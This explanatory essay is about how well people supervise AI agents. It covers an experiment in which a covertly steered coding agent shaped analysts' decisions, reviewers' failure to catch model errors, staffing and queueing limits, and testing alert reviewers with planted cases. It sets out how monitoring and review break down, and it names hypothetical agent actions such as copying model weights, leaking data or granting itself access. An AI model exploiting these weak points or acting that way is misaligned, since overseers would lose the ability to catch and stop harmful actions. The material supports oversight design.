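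Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the statistics of estimating what effect something had, to analyse data with Claude Code. The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members paid advice. The analysts had to estimate how much the advice raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or end the programme. The most detailed account of the design is *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It reports that the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%, and that each of four decisions about method could move the estimate by several percentage points.

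Each decision had two defensible options. For each analyst and decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the subject and make the best honest case for that option. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

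They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how much each changed over time, or directly with statistical adjustments | 82% |
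| Which farms to cover | Those in the programme, or all members | 81% |

Herdağdelen and colleagues measured the agent's influence by taking the share of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it and subtracting the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference would be zero if the advice had no effect and 100 points if analysts always followed it. The measured difference was 72 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. This measure needs no answer key, because the coin flips make the two groups of analysts comparable in everything except the advice.

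The figure measures how much the agent influenced the analysts. Both options were defensible, so following the agent did not make an analysis wrong. But the agent's choice came from a coin flip, which carries no information about which option is better, so the analysts gained nothing by following it.

The agent's effect on the analysts' final recommendations was weaker and statistically uncertain. Fifty-four per cent of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, and 36% did so when it favoured ending the programme. The estimated effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's target, which left less room for judgment.

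However, the earlier choices had helped to produce that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four decisions about method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent could therefore affect a conclusion by influencing the choices that lead to it, even if it says little about the conclusion itself.

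### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions about method were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 73.

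The 15% figure does not prove that the other analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. They were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and someone persuaded by an argument might repeat it without saying where it came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues also could not tell whether people were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a manager who read these explanations would have seen little sign of the agent's part in the analysis. The data scientist Stephen Turner similarly argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

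IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference between experts and novices. Expertise may matter more when work can be clearly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a study of 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data science hiring test. People who delegated more finished more of the test but more often produced invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to break the task down and check the agent's work, even if they finished less.

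### Limits of the trial

The researchers told the agent to favour one side, so the trial tested how much an agent can influence people, not how much Claude Code ordinarily does. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) lists other limits. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

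The agent also favoured particular options when the researchers assigned it no positions, choosing the same five in 91% of runs. If a hundred analysts used it, many might reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The same could happen at a lab whose staff all use one model to analyse safety tests before a release.

The trial is not evidence that analysts should stop using AI. According to 新智元, 11 other analysts chose to work without it, and six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used Claude Code. The group without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. This group was small and self-selected, so the comparison is weak, but the difference in errors was large.

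### When AI helps people check AI

An AI assistant can raise people's overall accuracy and still make them worse at catching its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues looked for this effect in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included spotting deception, judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe and checking facts. They use "complementarity" for what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people and AI together outperform either alone.

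Groups of three raters working without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. Sonnet's mistakes also overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than either model's did with people's. This is a reason to keep people involved even when they are no more accurate than a second model.

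Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater. The researchers measured raters' accuracy separately on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. In the invented example above, those figures would be 97% and 14%.

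| | Without help | Sonnet's possible answers | Gemini's division into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. On questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's, and these gains offset the loss in overall accuracy. Help also made people worse at recognising unsafe agent plans. They identified 89.7% without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's and 84.9% with Gemini's.

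The comparisons are observational, so they do not show that the help caused the changes. On two sets of factual questions, the benchmark models could search the web and the assistants could not, so the advice people saw sometimes differed from the benchmark answer. The raters were online workers rather than a lab's analysts. But the pattern appeared with both methods, and a lab that measured only overall accuracy would have missed it.

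Choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even the best selection rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than using whichever source was more accurate.

### Remedies for over-reliance

Some direct evidence supports asking people to record their own view before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, which is another reason not to judge a review process by how much its users like it.

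Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial suggests that forming a view first only partly protects people from relying too much on an agent. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading and writing a detailed plan. When the agent argued against two of the choices in it, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". These analysts had formed views without being asked to, so the cases do not test whether asking people to form a view first helps.

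In a lab, an analyst reviewing alerts would enter a verdict before seeing the AI monitor's, and the software would record any change. Members of a release committee would each write down a recommendation before reading an AI-drafted summary. This would take time, so the lab might require it only for the most serious alerts and a random sample of the others. The lab could also use the records to measure how often people switched to the AI's answer and, where the correct answer later became known, whether they were right to switch.

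In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option. This is a sensible response, but they did not test it.

Listing an alternative answer is probably not enough to help people reject a model's wrong one. In Shi and colleagues' study, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about values in conversations. Picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. Wrong answers that appeal to a model may also appeal to people. A lab could require its monitoring software to give the strongest case for blocking an action as well as for allowing it, but should first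 check that this helps analysts catch more dangerous actions.

Showing an AI's confidence helps only if that confidence is lower when the AI is wrong. A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a reviewer find the mistakes. When Shi and colleagues compared pairs of right and wrong answers, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer about 73% of the time and Gemini's about 68%, where chance would give 50%. Adjusting the confidence scores to match the models' accuracy more closely did not necessarily make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

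A lab could still use confidence scores to decide which alerts its analysts should read first. Using them to skip alerts entirely would be riskier, because the lab would never find the mistakes the model was most confident about. The lab should also send analysts a random sample of the high-confidence cases, and perhaps hide the score until they have given a verdict.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong. The analysts' habit of repeating the agent's arguments suggests a similar risk. But in Bono's trial, explanations helped security analysts work more efficiently. An explanation may be more useful when it directs people to something they can check, such as a forged sender address, than when it only makes a conclusion sound reasonable.

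Giving people the evidence without the AI's conclusion looks more promising. In a 2026 fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues cite, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. A lab's alert screen could likewise show the command, the files it would change and the relevant log entries, but not the monitor's assessment that the action is harmless.

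Most of these changes would make each review slower, but in Shi and colleagues' data, people who took much longer were not consistently more accurate. Before adopting a change, a lab should compare how many of the AI's mistakes its reviewers correct with and without the change.

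## How many AI agents can one person supervise?

The number of agents one person can supervise depends partly on how long the agents run before they need help, which may be minutes or hours, and partly on the person's workload, because people with too much to do start to miss things. A reviewer who spends longer on each alert also keeps other alerts waiting.

### Measuring workload

The best-known measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. In the full version, they also compare these six items in pairs to determine how much each counts towards the total. The questionnaire takes a few minutes, and researchers have used it in so many jobs that a lab could compare its analysts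 with air traffic controllers. But people answer from memory, and there is no agreed score above which work becomes unsafe. A user who has stopped reading permission prompts may honestly report that the job is easy. De Winter and Eisma also dispute the questionnaire's validity.

Researchers can instead give people a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If people miss more lights as the main job gets harder, they have less attention to spare. This method measures performance rather than opinion, but the second task adds to the workload, and some people will neglect the main job to do well on the second task. The method is better suited to a simulator than to an analyst handling real alerts.

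Physiological signs, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, give a continuous record without interrupting anyone. But pupil size also changes with screen brightness, and heart rate with coffee and worry. Researchers need a baseline for each person, and employees may not want their employer to have these data.

The easiest workload measure to collect is utilisation, the share of time a person is busy, which software can often calculate from its logs. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings used it as a proxy for moment-to-moment workload in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. But logs record clicks and miss thinking, so an analyst who puzzles over a strange command for five minutes without touching the mouse looks idle, while one who approves 50 prompts unread looks busy.

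These measures don't track whether analysts catch dangerous actions, so a lab would also have to count misses. If misses rise with workload, the analysts probably have too much to do. If misses rise while workload stays low, they may be bored.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers who work on robots call the number of robots one person can control "fan-out". The usual formula, which Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, took from earlier work on ground robots, is:

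fan-out = (unattended running time ÷ attention time) + 1

Suppose each AI agent runs for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of a person's attention. One person can supervise at most 18 ÷ 2 + 1 = 10 of these agents, because each takes up two minutes in every 20. Nine agents run while the tenth gets attention.

*Fan-out*, a 2004 conference paper by Olsen and Wood, used a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot works effectively after a command by the time a person spends interacting with it. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so the two times are nearly equal and a person can drive only one car. A coding agent that stops while it waits for an answer would score 9 instead of 10, because this formula counts only the agents at work.

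Running time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long each one ran before it reached its goal or got stuck. This consistently overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. Videotapes showed that users stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead, and set short goals because they didn't trust the robot with longer ones. A lab that estimated fan-out from how long its agents could run without help would probably make the same mistake.

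The formula also has a serious weakness as a guide to oversight, because it gives a higher limit to people who pay less attention. If the person in the example cuts each review from two minutes to ten seconds, the limit rises from 10 agents to 109. The attention time must therefore be the time a person needs to review the work properly, not the time people currently take.

### Why the real limit is lower

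The limit of ten assumes that agents stop one after another, like patients arriving exactly on time for appointments. Real agents stop unpredictably, and several may need help at once. Standard queueing theory gives the following averages if running times and attention times vary at random around 18 minutes and two minutes, and the person handles one request at a time:

| Agents assigned | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Agents running at a typical moment |
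|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.0 minutes | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.9 minutes | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 4.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 10.6 minutes | 8.8 |

Going from five agents to ten puts about three more to work, but going from ten to fifteen puts only about one more to work and leaves the person almost no time to think. Olsen and Wood described the same plateau with robots, and warned that performance could fall if surplus robots kept needing attention.

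Switching between agents makes this worse. Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two steps probably take longer as the number of robots grows, so the two minutes in the example might become three or four. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz measured the time needed to understand the situation, as well as the time needed to intervene, to judge whether one operator could handle several semi-autonomous vehicles.

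The largest delays in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came from problems that the operators had not noticed. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, in one session with seven events that required a new plan and another with 13. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula by adding waiting time to attention time. If each agent waits four minutes for two minutes of attention, the limit becomes 18 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1, or 4. The adjustment is harsh for coding agents, since a waiting agent doesn't take up anyone's attention. It makes more sense for drones, which may be flying into danger while they wait.

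In the experiment, the revised formula gave limits between 36% and 67% lower, depending on which of four versions of the planning software people used. The limit fell by 36% even with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

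Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also took inactivity as a sign that someone had missed a problem, so they may have counted people who were thinking as unaware. If the same reductions applied to AI agents, a limit of ten would fall to between three and six.

Estimates for automated vehicles vary just as widely, from two to 12 per person, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. The study attributes much of the disagreement to earlier experiments that combined watching vehicles with intervening, since some interventions take far longer than others. In its own experiment, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated vehicles without intervening. Coventry University reported that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. That number can't be applied to coding agents, which differ in how often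 they need help and how hard their mistakes are to see.

### Is 70% busy the limit?

Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Donmez and colleagues found that vehicles waited longer when operators were busier. Including this relationship in a computer simulation made its predictions more accurate.

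Queueing is a separate reason to leave people some slack. In the table, raising the share of time a person is busy from 64% to 83% doubles the average wait, and raising it to 98% more than doubles it again. The wait grows gradually, though, with no sudden jump at 70%. A lab might accept long waits for an agent tidying up documentation, but it would want someone free immediately if a model were trying to copy itself to an outside server.

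None of this evidence comes from people supervising AI agents. The workload can also be wrong below 70%, because, as Cummings and Mitchell note, people can lose track of a system when they are bored. Seventy per cent is a sensible first guess for a staffing plan, but the lab should change it if its own reviewers start missing problems at a lower or higher figure.

### A day's alerts

For analysts who review alerts, workload depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Suppose a lab's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitoring software flags 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones:

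- Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total: about 1,009 alerts, of which one in 112 is real

At three minutes each, the alerts take about 50 hours a day to review. An analyst who spends 70% of an eight-hour shift reviewing alerts provides 5.6 hours of review, so the lab needs nine analysts on duty every day. To cover weekends, it would have to employ about 13, before allowing for holidays and illness.

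The false alarm rate in this example may be too low. In Anthropic's earlier figures for real traffic, its auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions. That classifier blocks actions instead of sending them to analysts, but at the same rate, analysts would receive about 4,000 false alarms a day and need 200 hours to review them.

Analysts would also miss some of the nine real alerts. Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real, and when targets were about that rare in Wolfe's image searches, people missed 30% of them. If analysts missed the same share, the lab would catch about six of the ten dangerous actions rather than nine. The vigilance decrement could reduce that number further during a long shift.

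### What hospitals learned about false alarms

Hospitals have the same problem with bedside monitors. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that monitors in five intensive care units had produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients in 31 days. Audible alarms alone averaged 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers checked, 89% were false, compared with the 99% that would be false in the alert queue above.

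Staff who hear many false alarms may respond slowly, turn the volume down or switch alarms off, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that the nurses responded more slowly when they had recently heard more alarms that needed no action. The nurses may also have been busier at those times, which could explain some of the delay. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them ended in death. Alarm fatigue was one of several causes, along with faulty settings and alarms that staff couldn't hear.

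A team led by Deborah Whalen at Boston Medical Center adjusted the heart rate limits on one unit's monitors and removed alarms that nobody needed to act on. Audible alarms fell by 89%, without extra staff or new equipment. This was a before-and-after comparison on a single unit, but a lab could try the same approach by looking through old alerts for types that have never led to action and no longer flagging them. It would have to keep checking a sample of what it had stopped flagging, since a type of alert that has always been false may one day be real.

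### Anthropic's own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary. With a 40-hour week, that is 760 agent hours per person, or more than four agents running day and night.

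These ratios do not measure how many agents anyone watched at once. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* explains that an agent can start helpers, and the count adds their hours to its own. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the ratios also assume employees work 40 hours a week, so the ratios would be lower if employees worked longer.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long people would take to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly figures by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent an entire 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

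People check code more slowly than 250 words a minute, so carefully reviewing even a small share of that output could fill an engineer's week. Much of it probably doesn't need reading, but Anthropic's staff must choose what to review, and the quality of their oversight depends on how well they choose.

One engineer complained that agents asked for help with trivial problems as urgently as if they were emergencies. Hochstein relates this to an old argument in automation research that a machine needs some model of what people are doing before it can judge when to interrupt them.

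*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that an agent was waiting for a person during about 80% of the time in Claude sessions. Employees evidently had more agents than they could keep busy. Idle agents are not necessarily a problem, and Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping them busy matters to the business. The backlog becomes a safety problem if people rush their reviews to clear it.

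The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, or "meta-work", also rose from 10% to 22%. This work includes reviewing agents' plans and building dashboards to monitor them. Some of these tools may save attention later, but building and maintaining them takes attention too.

The study was about employment and did not measure how many of the agents' mistakes people caught. The nearest evidence is a comparison that found no difference in how often employees later deleted or reversed code written by agents and code written by people. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of the agents' code, but employees can reverse only the mistakes they notice.

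### Eight tutors and a chatbot

Oversight can go badly even when the workload is reasonable. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Alongside their teaching, the tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each had to comment on at least five a week. The tutors skipped most of the students' 2,493 interactions with the assistant.

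The tutors found the workload manageable, but they complained that the job was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also didn't know exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave, and one tutor noticed judging the same kind of behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another.

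In the ninth week the researchers changed the software so that tutors could filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, for the only time in the study. Tutors liked choosing what to review and discussing it with colleagues, but they still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues concluded that no interface could fix this while the tutors' comments so rarely affected the assistant. Someone also had to decide what counted as good behaviour, which the software couldn't do.

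The study involved only eight tutors and low stakes, so it is weak evidence of how analysts at a lab would feel, and it did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. But a lab that measured only its analysts' busy time would not have detected any of the tutors' complaints. It could prevent some of them with little effort by giving analysts clear criteria and telling them what happened after they reported a problem.

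### What a workload study would settle

A lab could give analysts queues of different lengths and record their workload, time per alert and misses. The most important result for staffing would be how long a proper review takes. If a review took four minutes instead of three, the alert queue above would need 12 analysts a day instead of nine.

The study would also help the lab decide how sensitive to make its monitoring software. Suppose a more sensitive setting flags 95% of dangerous actions instead of 90%, but raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The same nine analysts would have about 5,000 alerts to review and 36 seconds for each. If they recognised 80% of real alerts before the change, the lab was catching 72% of dangerous actions. To catch more with the new setting, they would have to recognise at least 76% of real alerts in a fifth of the time, and tests of the software alone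 can't show whether they would.

Shift length is easier to study because the lab can plot misses against the time since an analyst's last break. The results might differ between a quiet night shift and a busy afternoon, so one limit may not suit both.

To find out when to stop adding agents, the lab would have to test people with different numbers of them. Because each number needs many trials, Olsen and Wood preferred to give people far more robots than they could use and count how many were active on average. That shortcut measures output, which can keep rising after oversight starts to get worse. In the queueing example, going from 10 agents to 15 increases the number working by about 18%, but leaves the person idle only 2% of the time. If reviewers with 15 agents miss more dangerous actions than reviewers with 10, the lab should stop at 10 or hire another reviewer.

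## How could a lab test its oversight before relying on it?

A lab could borrow a method from nuclear power. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) to check how a plant's designers have planned for the people who will run it. The designers list what the plant has to do and divide this work between people and machines. They break the people's share into tasks, design screens, procedures and training for those tasks, and then test real operators in a simulator. A lab could follow the same sequence for the alert reviewers in the earlier staffing example, in which nine analysts a day handle about 1,009 alerts, nine of them real, about the lab's internal coding agents.

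### Dividing up the work

Function allocation means deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines. The NRC gives the example of an action that must follow within seconds of a pump stopping. Operators are unlikely to notice and respond that fast, so the designers should probably automate it. There are also options between fully manual and fully automatic control. In "operation by consent", the automation takes over when a person tells it to. In "operation by exception", it works alone except in situations the designers have reserved for a person.

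For the lab, the result might look like this:

| Function | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a million actions a day | Software | Nobody could read them all |
| Block an upload of the model's own weights | Software, immediately | The harm takes seconds |
| Judge whether a flagged action was dangerous | Analyst | The answer often depends on what the agent's user wanted |
| Suspend the agent | Software for the most serious alerts, analyst for the rest | Suspending every flagged agent would interrupt about 1,000 harmless jobs a day |
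| Find out what else the agent changed | Analyst, with software to search the logs | The search is large, but someone has to decide what matters |

Task analysis then breaks each of the analyst's functions into steps. To judge an alert, an analyst must read what the user asked for, see what the agent did, work out the effect and decide whether the agent had permission. For each step, the lab records what information the analyst needs, how long the step takes and what mistakes are likely. It might find that the alert screen shows the agent's command but not the user's request, so analysts spend one of their three minutes looking for it in another program, or skip that step when they are busy. The lab could fix this before testing anyone.

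The analysis also identifies the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. For these analysts, they are probably recognising a dangerous action, suspending the right agent, and telling whoever has to repair the damage.

### How an order to stop can fail

Hazard analysis looks for ways the arrangement could lead to harm. Older methods mostly trace accidents to a part that broke. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of work by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can include people's mistakes as well as accidents in which nothing broke. It has four steps:

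1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back.
3. For each order a controller can give, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Trace the reasons this might happen.

In the third step, the analyst's order to suspend an agent could be unsafe in four ways:

| Problem | Example | Possible cause |
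|---|---|---|
| The order never comes | An analyst closes a real alert | The last 200 alerts of that kind were false |
| The order itself does harm | An analyst suspends a harmless agent that is halfway through moving a database | The screen does not show what the agent is doing |
| The order comes at the wrong time | The agent's code is already in production | A manager had to approve the suspension and was asleep |
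| The order ends too soon | The agent resumes with access it should not have | The analyst's shift ended before anyone removed the access |

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes problems of timing and duration as especially hard to overcome with AI, because the system may act much faster than the people controlling it.

The lab can express this concern as a time limit. Suppose an agent's code reaches production an hour after the agent finishes. If the monitoring software takes 30 minutes to raise an alert, the alert waits 10 minutes in the queue and the review takes 3 minutes, the analyst has 17 minutes left to stop the code. If a manager then needs 20 minutes to approve the decision, the approval will always come too late, however good the analysts are.

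### The Oxford and SaferAI study

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) has already applied methods like these to internal coding agents. Carlucci is at the University of Oxford, and one co-author works for the research organisation SaferAI. They analysed a generic lab that they reconstructed from public documents, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They define "loss of control" to include not only a model escaping but any situation in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to code or infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

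One of the three methods, STECA, looks for gaps in a plan before anyone builds the system. In this case, the plan was the labs' safety policies. The policies described access controls and monitoring in some detail but were much vaguer about who was responsible for the rules behind them. They named no person or team to pause or restrict a model when confidence in it fell. One named official could approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but the policies named nobody with the matching power to scale that use back. The labs may have assigned these jobs privately.

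Carlucci and colleagues also used STPA on a simplified lab with a safety team, a software engineer, a coding agent and the company's code. They highlighted the danger that the safety team shuts an agent down only after it has produced harmful output. The team might get its information late, or it might see the problem at once but be delayed by company procedures. They generated about 250 such scenarios and grouped them into 35 types. Several types concern people directly, such as analysts who lack the expertise to recognise a problem, or who each assume someone else is dealing with it.

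The remaining method, FRAM, looks for trouble that builds up through ordinary work even if nothing fails. It produced four patterns:

- Several safeguards weaken together. Staff grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything and review more code in the same time, and each decision seems reasonable.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
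- Code and tests written by agents accumulate until they become the standard for judging the agents' next changes.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

The study did not test or observe any real reviewers. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, whereas they had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. They used a language model to suggest scenarios and patterns, which they then checked, and they warn that this may have influenced which ones they considered. They chose not to rank the dangers because the public record has no data on how often any of them occur. Their results are a good list of things for a lab to test, but not evidence that its reviewers are failing.

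Anthropic acknowledged in an April 2026 risk report, which Carlucci and colleagues quote, that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

### Designing the validation test

The next step is to test the finished oversight system with the people who will use it, as the FDA often expects for risky medical devices. The lab could build a copy of the alert screen and replay alerts it has already resolved, with dangerous cases planted among them. The NRC wants a simulator to reproduce even the delays before information reaches operators, so an alert that normally arrives 30 minutes late should arrive just as late in the lab's simulator.

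The NRC expects participants to be real operators, not engineers or trainers, and bars the plant from picking its best crews. People who helped design the system can't take or run the test. The lab should likewise test night staff and new recruits, on shifts with the fewest people it would ever have on duty. It should also first try the test on people who won't take the real one. That could be awkward for a lab with only 13 analysts, though two might be enough for a trial run.

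The planted cases should come from the hazard analysis. In these cases, the agent deletes data, leaks data, or gives itself more access than it needs. Half could include a plausible explanation from the agent, to test whether explanations mislead the analysts. Some should arrive at a change of shift, or at night when a manager has to approve a suspension.

The planted cases also have to be about as rare as real ones, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In the staffing example, one alert in 112 is real. An analyst who spends three minutes on each alert reviews 112 per shift, so each analyst should get about one planted case per shift.

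Before the test starts, the lab has to decide what counts as passing. The NRC will not accept a promise to work out these details later. It wants to see the scenarios and the pass mark for each in advance. Measures such as workload can help explain a failure without counting towards the result. For the analysts, the rules might be:

- An analyst catches a planted case only by recognising it, suspending the right agent and reporting it, all within 30 minutes of the alert.
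- The test must establish that analysts catch more than 90% of such cases.
- Analysts may escalate no more than 2% of harmless alerts, or about 20 a day across the team. Without this rule, they could pass by escalating everything.

The 90% figure should come from what the lab claims elsewhere, such as a safety case that assumes analysts catch nine in ten of the dangerous actions that reach them. If the software flags only 90% of dangerous actions, the software and analysts together catch about 81%. The lab could test the software too by planting dangerous actions in the agents' logs instead of alerts in the queue.

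### Why 29 planted cases?

The analysts have to catch 29 planted cases out of 29 to establish with 95% confidence that their detection rate is above 90%. If their true rate were only 90%, the chance of 29 catches in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. With 28 cases it would be 5.2%, just over the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

At one planted case per shift, 29 cases take 29 shifts, or a little over three days for nine analysts. But a test with no room for error also fails many good teams. A team that catches 95% of dangerous actions would pass only 23% of the time. The lab can allow a miss or two if it plants more cases:

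| Planted cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

The lab has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plants 29 cases but adds 17 more if the team misses one, so that it can use the second row. A team that truly catches 90% of cases would then have a 7.2% chance of passing instead of 4.7%, because it gets a second try.

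The calculation assumes that every case is equally hard to catch and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. The result also applies only to the kinds of case the lab planted, so 29 cases of deleted files wouldn't show how well analysts catch leaks. Testing deletions, leaks and excessive access separately would take 87 cases, or about ten days for nine analysts.

A slower queue would be much harder to test. Carlucci and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review roughly 30 summaries of agent activity a week. If one summary in 112 were a planted case, it would take about two years to get through 29 of them. To finish sooner, the lab would have to plant cases more often, which would probably make the results look too good.

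In five months of monitoring at OpenAI, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and none triggered the highest level, according to IT Brief UK. Many came from OpenAI's own staff deliberately testing the system. These tests may be close to planted cases, and OpenAI could report how many of them its reviewers recognised without being told.

### Planted cases and real ones

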